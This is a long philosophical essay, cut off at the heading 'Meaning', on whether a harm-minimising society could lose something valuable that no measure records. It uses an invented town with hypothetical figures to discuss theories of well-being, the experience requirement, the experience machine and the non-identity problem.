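# Whether a perfectly safe society can lose something human when no harm can be measured

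## What the question asks

In philosophy, well-being, or welfare, means how well a life goes for the person living it. Governments that try to protect it mostly count what damages it, such as deaths, injuries, illness and distress. Suppose a government became so good at preventing these harms that every indicator it tracked held steady or improved year after year. The ethical question is whether people in such a "safe society" could still have lost something that mattered. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "loss", which people use for at least four different claims.

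A fictional town with invented figures will help distinguish the claims. Alderby has 40,000 residents, and for thirty years its council's only aim has been to reduce harm. The council publishes a dashboard with six indicators.

| Indicator | Year 0 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from injury, per 100,000 residents a year | 52 | 11 |
| Days of illness per resident a year | 12 | 7 |
| Adults with depression at the yearly screening | 9% | 4% |
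| Crimes per 1,000 residents a year | 68 | 15 |
| Adults who report that they are often lonely | 13% | 6% |
| Average life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 7.1 | 7.8 |

At the old rate of fatal injury, about sixteen more Alderby residents would die every year. Anyone who mourns what Alderby has lost has to weigh it against those deaths.

Other things changed over the same thirty years. The council filled in the quarry pool where teenagers used to dive, and built a heated one with lifeguards. Trained mediators now step into quarrels before anyone has done much damage. The last yard that built wooden boats by hand shut when its owner retired, since nobody wanted to learn the trade. A railing now runs along the harbour wall. The council quietly pays people to turn up at concerts, club nights and birthday drinks as part of its loneliness programme.

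### Worse than what?

The dashboard compares one date with another, but the most prominent comparative definition of harm, the counterfactual account, compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Carlson (2018) gives the standard formulation for overall harm: an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred.

The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose that Alderby without its programme, but with the same wages and medicine, would have reached an average life satisfaction of 8.2. Then satisfaction is 0.7 points above where it began and 0.4 points below where it would have been. Neither column of the dashboard could contain the 8.2. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi discuss a case that shows why a before-and-after comparison is not enough. Someone stops an ambulance on its way to a patient. The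 patient is no worse off than she was a minute earlier, but the person who stopped the ambulance has plainly harmed her.

An event can harm someone in one respect and still leave them better off overall. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. She may be better off for having scored, but the twisted ankle is still a harm. Alderby could be similar, so whether its people have lost anything is a separate question from whether the bargain was worth it.

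The counterfactual account has well-known difficulties. It does not easily distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit her, though this matters less for deciding whether the residents are missing something than for assigning blame. It also gives odd results when a second party would have done the same thing. If an insurer would have closed the quarry pool anyway, the account implies that the council harmed nobody by closing it, even though the divers lost their pool. For present purposes, the remedy is to fix the alternative in advance as an Alderby with the same prosperity and medicine but without the drive to minimise harm.

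McLeod and colleagues would drop the counterfactual comparison and define harm through needs. Roughly, conduct harms a creature if it damages or obstructs the capacities by which the creature meets its needs. Their example is a zoo jaguar that probably eats more regularly than it would in the wild. They hold that it is still worse off, because it can exercise its full range of capacities only in the wild. Many people suspect something similar about places like Alderby. But the example persuades only someone who already thinks that using one's powers is part of a good life, whatever it feels like. The counterfactual account is neutral on this, which is a reason to keep it as the definition here and to argue separately about what makes a life better or worse.

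### Three theories of what makes a life go well

Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) sorted theories of wellbeing into three families. This division has become standard, and the Happier Lives Institute's introduction, *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), still uses it.

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) states it as the claim that two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains fared equally well in every respect. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates a problem with this measure. If an oyster feels some faint pleasure and lives long enough, its life must at some point become better than eighty years of rich human life. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results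 by adding quality to the measure, so that no amount of animal comfort could match the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics have long replied that quality of this sort is a second value, distinct from pleasure.

A hedonist can hold that Alderby has lost something even if its dashboard shows no harm. Five of the six indicators count bad things, and the sixth records a verdict on life rather than an amount of pleasure. Bramble also gives weight to the diversity of a person's pleasures. If thirty years of safety have left residents with fewer kinds of pleasure, a hedonist who shares his view can count that as a loss.

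Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she actually gets what she wants, rather than merely believing she has it. Parfit limits the relevant desires to those about one's own life. If you wish a sick stranger well and never learn that he recovered, his recovery does not make your life go better. Parfit also describes an exiled father who wanted above all to raise his children well, made mistakes that ruined their lives, and can never find out. On the theory Parfit describes, the father's life has gone worse. Economists came to favour desire theories for the practical reason that choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasures are inside people's heads and hard to compare.

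The difficult case for Alderby is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the orphan monk. He entered the monastery as a small child. When he is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, he stays, because he has no conception of either life. He gets what he wants, but he might still have been better off as a cook. Some desire theorists respond by asking what he would want if he knew all the facts. Residents born after the quarry pool closed may be in the monk's position.

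Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated, or deprived of liberty or dignity. These theories most readily allow that people in a contented town could have lost something. Critics usually object that the theories are élitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither like nor want it. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. Another is that believing something is good for people does not justify imposing it on them. A council could believe that diving into quarries develops character and still let people choose not to do it.

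### Four claims about Alderby

Some residents may feel a loss that no indicator records. Marta, a hypothetical resident, finds her evenings flat, but she is neither depressed nor lonely, and she rates her life an 8 on the survey. Nobody asks her whether she is bored or when she was last excited. All three families of theory can count her flat evenings as a loss, provided they would otherwise have been livelier.

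Residents may also be worse off without feeling it. Suppose Tom's jazz trio plays to a full room every Friday, but the council pays a third of the audience to attend. Tom wants people to come for the music, and he will never find out about the payments. A desire theorist thinks he is worse off than he would be with a smaller, unpaid crowd, and so does anyone who thinks being deceived is bad for a person in itself. A hedonist disagrees, as long as the Fridays feel the same to him and the deception has no other effects.

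Another claim is that something valuable has gone although no one is worse off. The boatbuilder retired happily, no young person wanted the work, fibreglass boats serve everyone well, and nobody misses the old ones. Separating "good" from "good for" helps explain this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Someone who thinks a four-century-old craft had that kind of value can regret its end without thinking that anyone was harmed. Welfarists cannot, because they hold that only the well-being of individuals makes an outcome good or bad.

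Finally, people may dislike a change that is no loss at all. Older residents hate the harbour railing, but if it had stood there since their childhood, they would probably sign petitions to save it. Status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things to stay as they are, can produce the same tone of regret as a real loss. The residents' irritation is itself a small downside, since they feel it, but it is not evidence that the bare wall was better.

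A resident might say "this town has lost something" and mean all four at once. This is a reason to be suspicious when a writer moves from one to another within a page, using Marta's boredom as evidence for a conclusion about the boats.

### Unmeasured, unmeasurable and unfelt

People also confuse three descriptions of a loss. Current indicators do not record an unmeasured loss, though a better indicator might. No indicator of people's health, behaviour or reports could record an unmeasurable loss. An unfelt loss makes no difference to anyone's experience.

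Marta's loss is unmeasured, but the council could measure it by adding one question to next year's survey. A loss can be measurable even when nobody feels it, as with Tom's, because the council's payroll lists everyone it has paid to clap.

People are worse at reading their own experience than they suppose, so a whole town could answer a survey honestly and still miss a change in how daily life feels. Bramble quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel on washing the dishes. Schwitzgebel's wife remarks that he seems angry about it. He sincerely looks inward and finds no anger, but he is wrong. His wife saw the anger in his face, however, so an observer could have recorded what he failed to report. A felt loss would be unmeasurable only if it didn't show in people's faces, bodies or conduct either, and nothing in the dishes example suggests that such a loss exists.

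An argument for one kind of loss therefore doesn't establish the others. If the survey omitted boredom, it left a loss unmeasured, but that is no reason to think that anything is impossible to measure. Showing that deception damages a life establishes that unfelt losses are possible, but whether Alderby has suffered one depends on what happens there.

Measurement can never show that a change is bad. A count of boatbuilders can show that their number fell from one to none, but people have to judge whether that is bad. People make the same kind of judgment about deaths from injury, but they agree so completely that they hardly notice making it.

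### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can agree that surveys leave things out and that councils should improve them. But she denies that anyone has a reason to regret a loss that makes no difference to anyone.

Her argument has two premises. The first, which Larry Temkin calls the Slogan in *Harmful goods, harmless bads* (1993), is that one situation cannot be worse than another if there is no one for whom it is worse. Temkin has doubts about it but grants that it is widely accepted and underlies many arguments in philosophy and economics. The second is the experience requirement, which Bramble defends. It holds that two lives can differ in well-being only if they differ in how they feel from the inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* attributes the same thought to every theory that locates well-being in mental states alone. Together, the premises imply that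 if Alderby feels no worse to anyone than it otherwise would have, it is no worse. On this argument, Tom's hired audience and the wooden boats don't in themselves make Alderby worse, and an outsider's regret is a fact only about the outsider.

The sceptic's position is stronger than it may look, because she can still care about freedom and virtue. Temkin objects that the Slogan conflicts with such values. Ramsay's *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (2005) answers that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can be understood through their effects on persons. The sceptic can therefore value liberty and still ask, each time it is missing, whose life is worse as a result. The figure of sixteen residents a year also supports her position.

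Still, some of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in "makes no difference to anyone". If the phrase means that nobody's life goes worse, only people who reject the Slogan will object. If it means that nobody's experience changes, everyone who thinks Parfit's exiled parent had a worse life will object too. To dismiss Tom, the sceptic needs the claim about experience, which the Slogan doesn't support. She also needs it to be true that people in Alderby feel no worse, and Marta's dashboard score of 8 doesn't establish that.

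### What evidence could settle

Only argument about value can test the sceptic's two premises, and it usually ends in judgements about cases like Tom's. Experiments can then test whether those judgements are trustworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that something isn't proved valuable because most people care about it; at most, its value is the best explanation of why they care. If a bias explains their caring equally well, that inference is weaker, though the thing may still be valuable. In an imagined society, an author can remove one good while holding every indicator fixed, which no real council can do, but the author also decides how the inhabitants feel about the change.

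The rest of the evidence concerns what happens. Models of optimisation can show when pursuing a proxy measure (a quantity people track in place of something harder to measure) will reduce the goods it omits, on the assumption that those are goods. Well-being surveys can measure some losses that had gone unmeasured, as long as people feel the loss and can report it. Clinical studies of treatments that reduce distress can use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which the definition of harm requires. Alderby has no comparison group, and the studies cover patients, not a whole way of life. Reports from real places come closest to the town's situation but share its main difficulty, because nobody can observe what the place would otherwise have been.

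## Whether a loss that nobody feels can be a loss to anyone

The sceptic can dismiss the case of Tom's hired audience only if the experience requirement is true. James Griffin coined the phrase in *Well-Being* (1986) to distinguish desire theories from theories based only on mental states. Philosophers have since used it for several claims, some of which don't support the sceptic's argument.

Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, points out that some writers take the experience requirement to mean only that a good life must contain good experience. Wayne Sumner's theory meets that condition because it identifies well-being with authentic happiness. A person has to feel good and judge her life to be good, and her happiness must not depend on false information or on values that aren't really hers. On this theory Tom is doing worse than he thinks, because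 his happiness depends on a false belief about why people came. He could never be doing better than he thinks, since nobody does well without being happy. A theory can therefore make experience essential to a good life and still imply that Tom has lost something.

Griffin's own usage is closer to the claim that nothing affects a person's well-being unless it enters her experience. Even this claim leaves room for a loss that nobody feels. Hawkins describes, but does not defend, a view on which facts about the world can be good for a person, but only if she knows about them. With a genuine audience, Tom would know that people had come for the music, whereas now he only believes it. On that view, he would have a good that he now lacks, though both evenings would feel the same to him.

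The sceptic's version is stricter and closes the gap. Under it, any two people fare equally well over any period in which their experience feels the same. The same applies to one person in two possible versions of events. Experience here includes thoughts, moods and how things look, as well as pleasure and pain, so a person can accept the requirement without being a hedonist.

In Alderby, this version supports the sceptic about Tom. It also supports her about the wooden boats, unless somebody's days feel different without them. She can't use it to dismiss the quarry pool, because standing on a ledge above cold water presumably feels different from standing on a diving board beside a lifeguard. The requirement doesn't settle whether that difference is for the worse.

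### Losses that people do not notice

In an essay on why death is bad for the person who dies, Nagel (1970) imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. Somebody looks after him, his few desires are easy to meet, and he doesn't mind his condition. Nagel thinks the man has suffered a severe misfortune, although a real infant in the same state of mind has not. One can see the misfortune only by knowing the man's history and what his life could have been, because his present feelings don't reveal it. Nagel reasons similarly about death. Few people regret the time before they were born, so he concludes that they mind death because they lose the life they would have had, and not simply because they will spend a long time not existing.

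Someone who accepts the experience requirement can still count the man's injury as a loss, because it changes almost everything about how his life feels. He no longer follows an argument, gets a joke or looks forward to seeing a friend next week. The case is a more serious problem for simple hedonism, which only adds up pleasure, because an infant's pleasures might come to the same total as an adult's. A hedonist can answer it by also giving weight to the diversity of a person's pleasures, as Bramble does, since the injured man now has very few kinds.

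Nagel's case does establish that people can fail to notice a loss in their own experience. The man does not notice his loss, but he feels it in the sense defined earlier, because his experience would have been different without the injury.

Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, gives an example closer to Alderby, since it involves no injury. A three-year-old uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that produces any experience its user chooses. She chooses to taste chocolate cake without interruption for two years, then chooses it again because she has never known anything better. Kraut argues that her life goes badly because her experience is so narrow, not because it is an illusion. An endless supply of real cake, with no stomach ache, would leave her just as badly off. He concludes that people can be fully satisfied with their inner lives and still not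 be living as well as they could.

The same may be true of residents who grew up after the quarry closed. Their satisfaction wouldn't show that they have lost nothing, even if the experience requirement is correct.

### Two lives that feel the same

A case must keep experience fixed to test the requirement itself. One of the best known is Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version compares two lives in which he is successful and happy, and believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In the first life he is right, while in the second they are all deceiving him for their own gain and he never finds out. Both lives contain the same pleasures, but most readers are expected to think the first is better for him. Hawkins lists several similar cases, including Sumner's example of someone whose partner is secretly unfaithful and T.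 M. Scanlon's of a man whose supposed friends despise him.

Roger Crisp extended the idea to whole lives, in a case that Hawkins retells as a story about twins. Molly has a wonderful life and dies at a hundred. Scientists take her sister Polly away at birth and attach her to an experience machine, which gives her the same experiences as Molly, moment by moment, for the same hundred years. Polly also dies content. On the strict requirement, the two lives were equally good for the women who lived them, so anyone who thinks Molly's was better for her has to reject that requirement.

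Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug into the machine for life, and most people in later surveys refused. But refusing is poor evidence about well-being, because people also care about things other than their own well-being. Hawkins says that she would refuse because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and she would want to know even if the knowledge did her no good. Other people might fear a malfunction, or simply prefer the life they already have. Nobody in the story of the twins makes a choice, so these motives are less likely to distort readers' judgments about well-being. *How To Use the Experience Machine* (Lin, 2016) also recommends comparing lives that feel identical, and concludes that the comparison gives some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out.

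If Polly's life was worse, there are at least two possible reasons. One is that most of what she wanted never happened. She wanted to visit Japan, for instance, but only seemed to. Another is that she was ignorant of nearly everything about her own life. Hawkins separates these reasons by varying whether a desire comes true and whether the person knows it. Tom's Fridays can illustrate the result, if we assume the four evenings are otherwise alike.

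| Tom's Friday | If getting what he wants matters | If knowing the truth matters |
|---|---|---|
| People come for the music, and he knows it | Better | Better |
| People come for the music, but he thinks the council paid them | Better | Worse |
| The council pays people to come, and he knows it | Worse | Better |
| The council pays people to come, but he thinks they came for the music | Worse | Worse |

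This makes a practical difference to the council. A letter would solve the problem if the problem is Tom's ignorance, but if it is that too few people want to hear him, the letter would upset him without changing that. A theory can also count both as problems.

Another argument against the requirement is that if Tom found the payroll, he would think he had learned of something bad that had been going on for years. Nagel similarly argues that discovering a betrayal hurts because being betrayed is bad, and not the other way round. The strict requirement implies that nothing bad happened to Tom until he opened the file. A defender can reply that Tom cares about having a real audience for its own sake, and that people often care about things that do not affect their well-being. That would explain why the news hurts, but not why he would feel sorry for himself in particular.

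Not every illusion seems to involve a loss. Kraut imagines a listener in the machine who hears Bach's music for solo violin, every phrase perfectly clear, and believes that a violinist is playing in front of him. Kraut finds it implausible that the listener's enjoyment is worth less because no violinist is there. He seems right about Bach. But Tom's pleasure comes partly from what he believes other people think of his playing, and he is mistaken about that. The intuition about Molly and Polly may therefore depend mostly on friendship, love and achievement, and hardly at all on music or scenery.

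### Moral admiration and the freebie problem

Hedonists have replied that moral admiration can distort our comparison of two lives that feel identical, an argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014). In one version of Crisp's example, the person in the real world writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and shows courage, while her double in the machine gives the world nothing. Readers may admire the first life more and mistake their admiration for a judgement about which life was better for the person living it.

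This objection works well against examples full of novels and discoveries, but less well against Kagan's businessman, who runs the same company and treats his family the same way in both versions. Readers might still be reacting to the people who deceive him, but an example can leave them out too. Suppose Alderby's council has paid nobody, and Tom's room fills up every Friday only because the bar next door has no heating. No one has wronged Tom, and he plays as well as ever. Anyone who still thinks he is missing something is not reacting to wrongdoing. If the judgement fades once the council is innocent, moral disapproval was probably producing part of it.

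The encyclopedia adds a second objection, called the freebie problem. Nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true, so if two lives contain equal pleasure and only one offers contact with reality, a person loses nothing by choosing the real life and might benefit from it.

Someone can choose a real life over an equally pleasant one in the machine while doubting that reality makes a life better. In an invented example, Dana thinks there is a 5% chance that contact with reality is good for people in itself, in which case it would add 10 units to a life that contains 100 units of pleasure. The expected value of the real life is 100 + (0.05 × 10) = 100.5, against 100 for the machine. She should choose the real life, although she is 95% sure that the two are equally good. If the real life contained 2 units less pleasure, its expected value would fall to 98.5, and she should choose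 the machine. Nozick's original question did ask people to give up pleasure, so their refusals were better evidence that they valued reality, whatever other motives they had.

However, the freebie problem applies to choices more than to judgements. If someone asked Dana which twin had the better life, she would honestly say that the two lives were probably equal. A reader who says that Molly's was clearly better is not hedging a bet. The problem is a good reason to distrust a questionnaire that makes people pick one of two lives, because they may well answer as if choosing for themselves. It is a weaker reason to distrust a considered judgement that Polly missed out.

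### Must a benefit change the person?

Defenders of the requirement need a positive argument as well as doubts about the counterexamples. Kagan, who invented the businessman, also offered an argument that the man is no worse off for being deceived. Kagan (1992) asks whether well-being depends only on pleasure, on other mental states too, or also on facts outside the mind. His argument for leaving out external facts is that a benefit to a person has to make a difference to the person herself. A person consists of a body and a mind, and a payment to someone in the third row changes neither Tom's body nor his mind. Kagan finds the premise about benefits overwhelmingly plausible but admits that he has no argument for it.

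Critics can fairly object that the premise nearly assumes the conclusion. Some things can become true of a person without any change in him. Tom could become an uncle, for example, without changing at all. The two sides disagree about whether becoming better off is like that, or like getting a temperature, which does require a change in the person. The argument also doesn't establish the strict requirement. A disease without symptoms changes a person's body but not her experience, so Kagan's premise alone allows that the disease makes her worse off.

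Bramble argues that events after a person's death seem unable to change how well her life went, and that the requirement would explain this, since the dead feel nothing. But so would the principle that an event can directly affect how well someone's life goes only if it happens while she exists. That principle doesn't help the sceptic, because Tom is alive every Friday when the council's staff take their seats.

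### The sentience argument

A more ambitious defence comes from Willem van der Deijl. As Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, summarises it, van der Deijl argued in 2020 that the requirement is the best explanation of why only conscious beings have well-being. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Only sentient beings, meaning beings with conscious experience, have well-being.
2. If the requirement is false, some things can make a being better or worse off without any difference in its experience.
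3. A being with no experience at all could have some of those things. A computer might possess knowledge, for example, or achieve something by winning at Go.
4. That being would then have well-being, which contradicts the first premise. So the requirement is true.

The first premise is attractive because, as Lee observes, it sounds odd to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living, or whether your life is going better than Microsoft's. The premise also limits what people can mean when they say that Alderby itself has suffered. *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* describes Sumner's view that people speak literally of a group's good, although only individuals have well-being. If he is right, a town can't be the victim of a loss that none of its residents bears.

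Some philosophers reject the sentience argument's first premise, that welfare requires consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2025 that AI agents could have welfare without consciousness, and Veit defends the premise against them in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* But the argument can fail even if this premise is true.

Eden Lin disputes the step from people to computers. According to Lee, Lin explains why only conscious beings have well-being by supposing that every good includes some experience. Other parts of the good can lie outside experience. *Well-being as enjoying the good* (Kagan, 2009) describes a theory with this structure, on which being well off means taking pleasure in things that really are good. A computer can't enjoy what it knows, so its knowledge doesn't make it better off. But two people can enjoy themselves equally while only one has the friend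 or the achievement that both believe they have.

Made-up scores make this easier to see. Suppose a person's enjoyment counts double when the thing she enjoys is real. Tom gets 6 units of enjoyment from a Friday, which are worth 12 to him if the audience is genuine and 6 if it is hired. With a hired audience, he has a loss that he cannot feel. The computer has no enjoyment to double, so it has nothing to gain or lose. The requirement can therefore be false even though experience is necessary for every benefit.

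This reply works only if the experiential part requires consciousness. In *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, Mogensen examines a desire theory on which getting what one wants is good for a person only if it comes with positive feeling. Lin holds that such a theory limits well-being to conscious beings, but Mogensen disagrees. If Mogensen is right, Lin's reply needs a different theory of what is good for people. Kagan's theory may work, if enjoyment has to be conscious.

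Lee also weakens the sentience argument by separating what makes a being capable of faring well or badly from what makes it fare well. He compares this to how an object always has mass but has weight only when gravity acts on it. Likewise, a thermostat might have desires in some thin sense, and some of them might be satisfied, but only a conscious being would be better off as a result. Lee uses this view, which he doesn't hold himself, to show that someone can consistently accept the first premise and also hold that some goods involve no experience.

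Lee also speculates that something can be good for a being only if it affects whatever makes that being capable of well-being. If that is consciousness, every good has to affect consciousness. This wouldn't settle Tom's case, because enjoying a genuine audience certainly affects consciousness and could still be a good that Tom lacks.

In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, van der Deijl (2025) explains the first premise without relying on the strict requirement. He argues that a being gains a level of well-being when it becomes conscious, even if that level is neutral. He imagines a choice between giving a happy mental life to an unconscious robot, by fitting it with a module, and giving one to a conscious being who has never felt anything good or bad, by treating it. He thinks that passing over the conscious being would be unfair to it, because it already has a level of well-being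 that the treatment could raise, whereas the robot has none. This is a theory of moral status, and van der Deijl does not present it as a retreat from the strict requirement. Still, if a computer has no level of well-being to raise, that is enough to explain why its knowledge does it no good.

None of these arguments establishes the strict requirement. It could still be true, and some philosophers will find it obvious without an argument. But the main evidence is the judgement about cases like Molly and Polly, which counts against the requirement for most people who share it. The case for Tom's loss is reasonable, though it depends heavily on how trustworthy such judgements are.

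### Higher pleasures

Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures offers a way to regret a contented life without claiming that anyone has an unfelt loss. His test in *Utilitarianism* (1861) counts one pleasure as higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both well prefers it, even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other.

On this view, Nagel's injured man has lost the higher pleasures and kept some of the lower ones. The loss is in the quality of what he feels, though he doesn't notice it. A duller Alderby could have a milder version of the same problem. The distinction between higher and lower pleasures doesn't justify pitying Polly, because her pleasures feel exactly like Molly's and are therefore just as high.

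Kraut accepts the objection that Mill's "quality" is a second value and gives up the claim that only pleasure counts. He holds that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences, and that pleasure is only one element of good experience. Someone who stops in front of a painting may be puzzled by its story, moved by it and unsure what the artist meant, and all of this helps make the experience worth having. Even painful experiences can be worth having. Hawkins repeats Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who refused pain medication in his last illness because it dulled his thoughts. Freud preferred thinking clearly in pain to being comfortable but foggy, and both are experiences.

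It matters for Alderby whether enough comfort could make up for lost depth. Kraut discusses this through the example of an oyster that lives so long that its faint pleasures eventually outweigh a human life, a conclusion J. M. E. McTaggart accepted. One reply is that repeated pleasures are worth less and less. If the oyster's first year is worth 1 unit and each later year is worth half as much as the one before, its total will never exceed 2 units, however long it lives, so a human life worth 50 would always be better.

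Kraut prefers to say that some goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of the lower ones. A student who writes many C papers is not made better by their number than one who writes a few A papers. He thinks this needs no further explanation because anyone who has experienced both kinds of good can see it, but that reasoning will not persuade people who have experienced both and disagree.

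Both versions are hard to apply to the town. Mill's test requires judges who know both kinds of life. Alderby's older residents do, but they are also the most likely to prefer the past because it is familiar. Younger residents know only the life they have. Kraut's view depends on whether people still have a "sufficient amount" of the higher goods, and a town with concerts, friendships and libraries may have plenty even without a quarry.

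Higher pleasures also count in favour of safety. A railing that saves someone from drowning at twenty may give them sixty more years of love, music and argument. Ranking experiences by quality gives the council another reason to prevent those sixteen deaths a year, as well as a reason to worry about how its precautions affect everyone else's daily lives.

### What a believer in the requirement can still call a loss

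A person who accepts the requirement has to give up the purest version of Tom's complaint, in which no Friday feels any different, but not much else. She can still count Marta's flat evenings as a loss, along with a narrowing of experience that nobody notices, as with the child and her cake. If residents are less often absorbed, frightened, proud or surprised than they would have been, that can be a loss to them whatever they tell the survey, and even if their total pleasure is the same. Van der Deijl accepts goods of this kind. He thinks features of experience other than pleasure, such as self-understanding, can add to a person's well-being as long as she enjoys them.

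Deception also tends to affect experience sooner or later. Philosophers can stipulate that a hired audience feels the same as a genuine one, but Alderby's council would struggle to arrange it. People who have come for the money may look at their watches during the slow numbers and are unlikely to stay afterwards to argue about the drummer. If the payments became public, any resident whose birthday party was full would have reason to wonder whether the guests had been paid. Someone who accepts the requirement can object to all of these effects. She can also object to the council's lying to Tom, since the requirement concerns well-being and doesn't imply that harmless lies are permissible.

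Her disagreement with people who reject the requirement may then make little practical difference. Kraut allows that some parts of well-being might lie outside experience, but suggests that no amount of them would be worth as much as enough good experience. If so, the dispute would rarely affect what anyone should do. That conclusion seems too hasty for the businessman, whose family and colleagues are all false, but plausible for a musician with some paid listeners on a Friday.

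For most of what Alderby may have lost, then, the important comparison is between how life there feels and how it would have felt without the drive to minimise harm. A sixteen-year-old who has only ever swum in the heated pool can't miss the quarry. But if jumping into it would have given her a kind of excitement she now never has, and nothing else in her life makes up for it, even the sceptic has to count her as worse off.

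## Values that may be lost although no one is worse off

Calling that sixteen-year-old worse off assumes that she would have existed if Alderby had kept its quarry. This is doubtful for anyone born after the programme began, and almost certainly false for the town's third generation.

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, starts from the fact that each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, their child would have been somebody else. Any large policy affects whom people meet and when they have children, and the effects multiply with each generation. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim we would have been born even if railways and cars had never existed.

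Suppose Alderby keeps its programme, and by year 80 it has 10,000 residents whose grandparents were young when it began. Suppose a tenth of their parents' generation would have been born with or without the programme. A grandchild would have been born either way only if both her parents would have been. If the two parents' chances are independent, this is true of at most 100 of the 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), because the parents would also have had to meet and conceive the same child. Parfit allows a century or two for the overlap to vanish, but it is simpler to treat it as zero here.

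Iris, a hypothetical member of this generation, has a safe and pleasant life. If the council had left the quarry alone, she would never have existed, so she could not have grown up bolder. A life worth living is not worse for the person who has it than never existing, so the programme hasn't made her worse off. The same is true of her contemporaries, even if the other town's young people would have been much happier.

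This is easy to miss because "Alderby's young people" can mean these particular people or whichever young people the town has. Parfit gives the example of a general who makes sure he is always on the winning side, either by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Likewise, "Alderby's young people would have been bolder" may be true only because the town would have had different young people.

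The argument is an equal problem for the council. The people who drown in the other Alderby would not exist in the safe town, so if their lives were worth living, the other town isn't worse for them either. A sceptic who believes that every loss must be a loss to somebody therefore cannot credit the original decision with the third generation's low death rate. She can still object to removing the railing tomorrow, since that would endanger people who are alive today.

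Parfit describes a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child now and gives it a poor start in life, when she could have waited and given a different child a better one. Her decision is not worse for the child she has, but Parfit still thinks it would have been better if she had waited. He proposes a principle, Q, that implies this. Under Q, if two outcomes have the same number of people, the one whose people have the lower quality of life is worse, whoever those people are.

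Q contradicts the Slogan, the sceptic's premise that nothing can be worse unless it is worse for someone. But Q is compatible with welfarism, because it ranks outcomes only by how well individual lives go. Suppose, with invented scores, that Iris's generation has an average well-being of 70, and that the 10,000 people who would have lived instead would have averaged 80. Q implies that the safe town is worse, although it is worse for no one. If both averages are 80, Q gives no reason to prefer either town. Anyone who still thinks the safe town has lost something must appeal to a value other than well-being.

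Some philosophers prefer not to compare different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes theories on which a choice can harm or wrong a person without making her worse off. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, also resists Parfit's move towards an impersonal ethics. One could similarly argue that Alderby stunted Iris even though she owes it her existence. But "stunted" implies a standard, and since Iris is happy and has what she wants, that standard must be something other than her satisfaction. The main candidates are self-direction, meaning and human excellence.

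### Self-direction

In the chapter on individuality in *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considers a person whom others guide along a good path and keep out of harm's way, so that he never has to use his own judgement. Mill questions this person's "comparative worth as a human being", arguing that what kind of people we are matters, as well as what we do. He then imagines automatons that build houses, grow corn and even say prayers. He thinks exchanging ordinary men and women for them would be a considerable loss, although the houses and the corn would be the same.

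Mill argues that judgement, self-control and moral feeling develop through use, as muscles do, and that people use them only when they make choices. He takes the ideal from the Prussian scholar and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt, whom he quotes as saying that the end of man is the "highest and most harmonious development of his powers". Alderby's mediators step into quarrels early, so Iris has rarely had to end one herself. She also can't exercise the freedom Mill defends, to act at her own risk and peril, at least where the council has removed the peril.

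The main difficulty with using this argument against welfarism is that Mill apparently thinks a person who directs her own life is better off for it, since he titled his chapter "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* adds that he believed a "desire of perfection" to be part of human nature, in which case a life without self-development also frustrates something people want. In *Negative Perfectionism*, von Platz (2012) reads him as valuing the higher faculties because they are the source of higher pleasures. On any of these readings, Iris's lack of practice lowers her well-being, and if her score really is 80, it already reflects that loss.

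A critic could instead judge Iris's worth as a human being on a separate scale, where she scores low however well her life goes for her. That would provide the missing value, but it is hard to reconcile with utilitarianism. Gray, in *Mill*, describes a long tradition of readers who thought Mill's commitments to utility and individuality conflicted for roughly this reason.

Variety raises a similar question. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* asks readers to compare a future of varied, fulfilling lives with one in which the same number of people all live an identical, excellent life. It claims, without citing a survey, that most people would overwhelmingly prefer the first. William MacAskill's theory of saturationism supports that preference, because it holds that each additional life of the same kind adds less value to the world. The essay itself argues that variety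 matters because people find out which lives are worth living only by trying them. If so, a uniform Alderby has lost a way to discover its mistakes. But its later residents would probably suffer from those mistakes, so a welfarist can recognise this loss.

### Meaning

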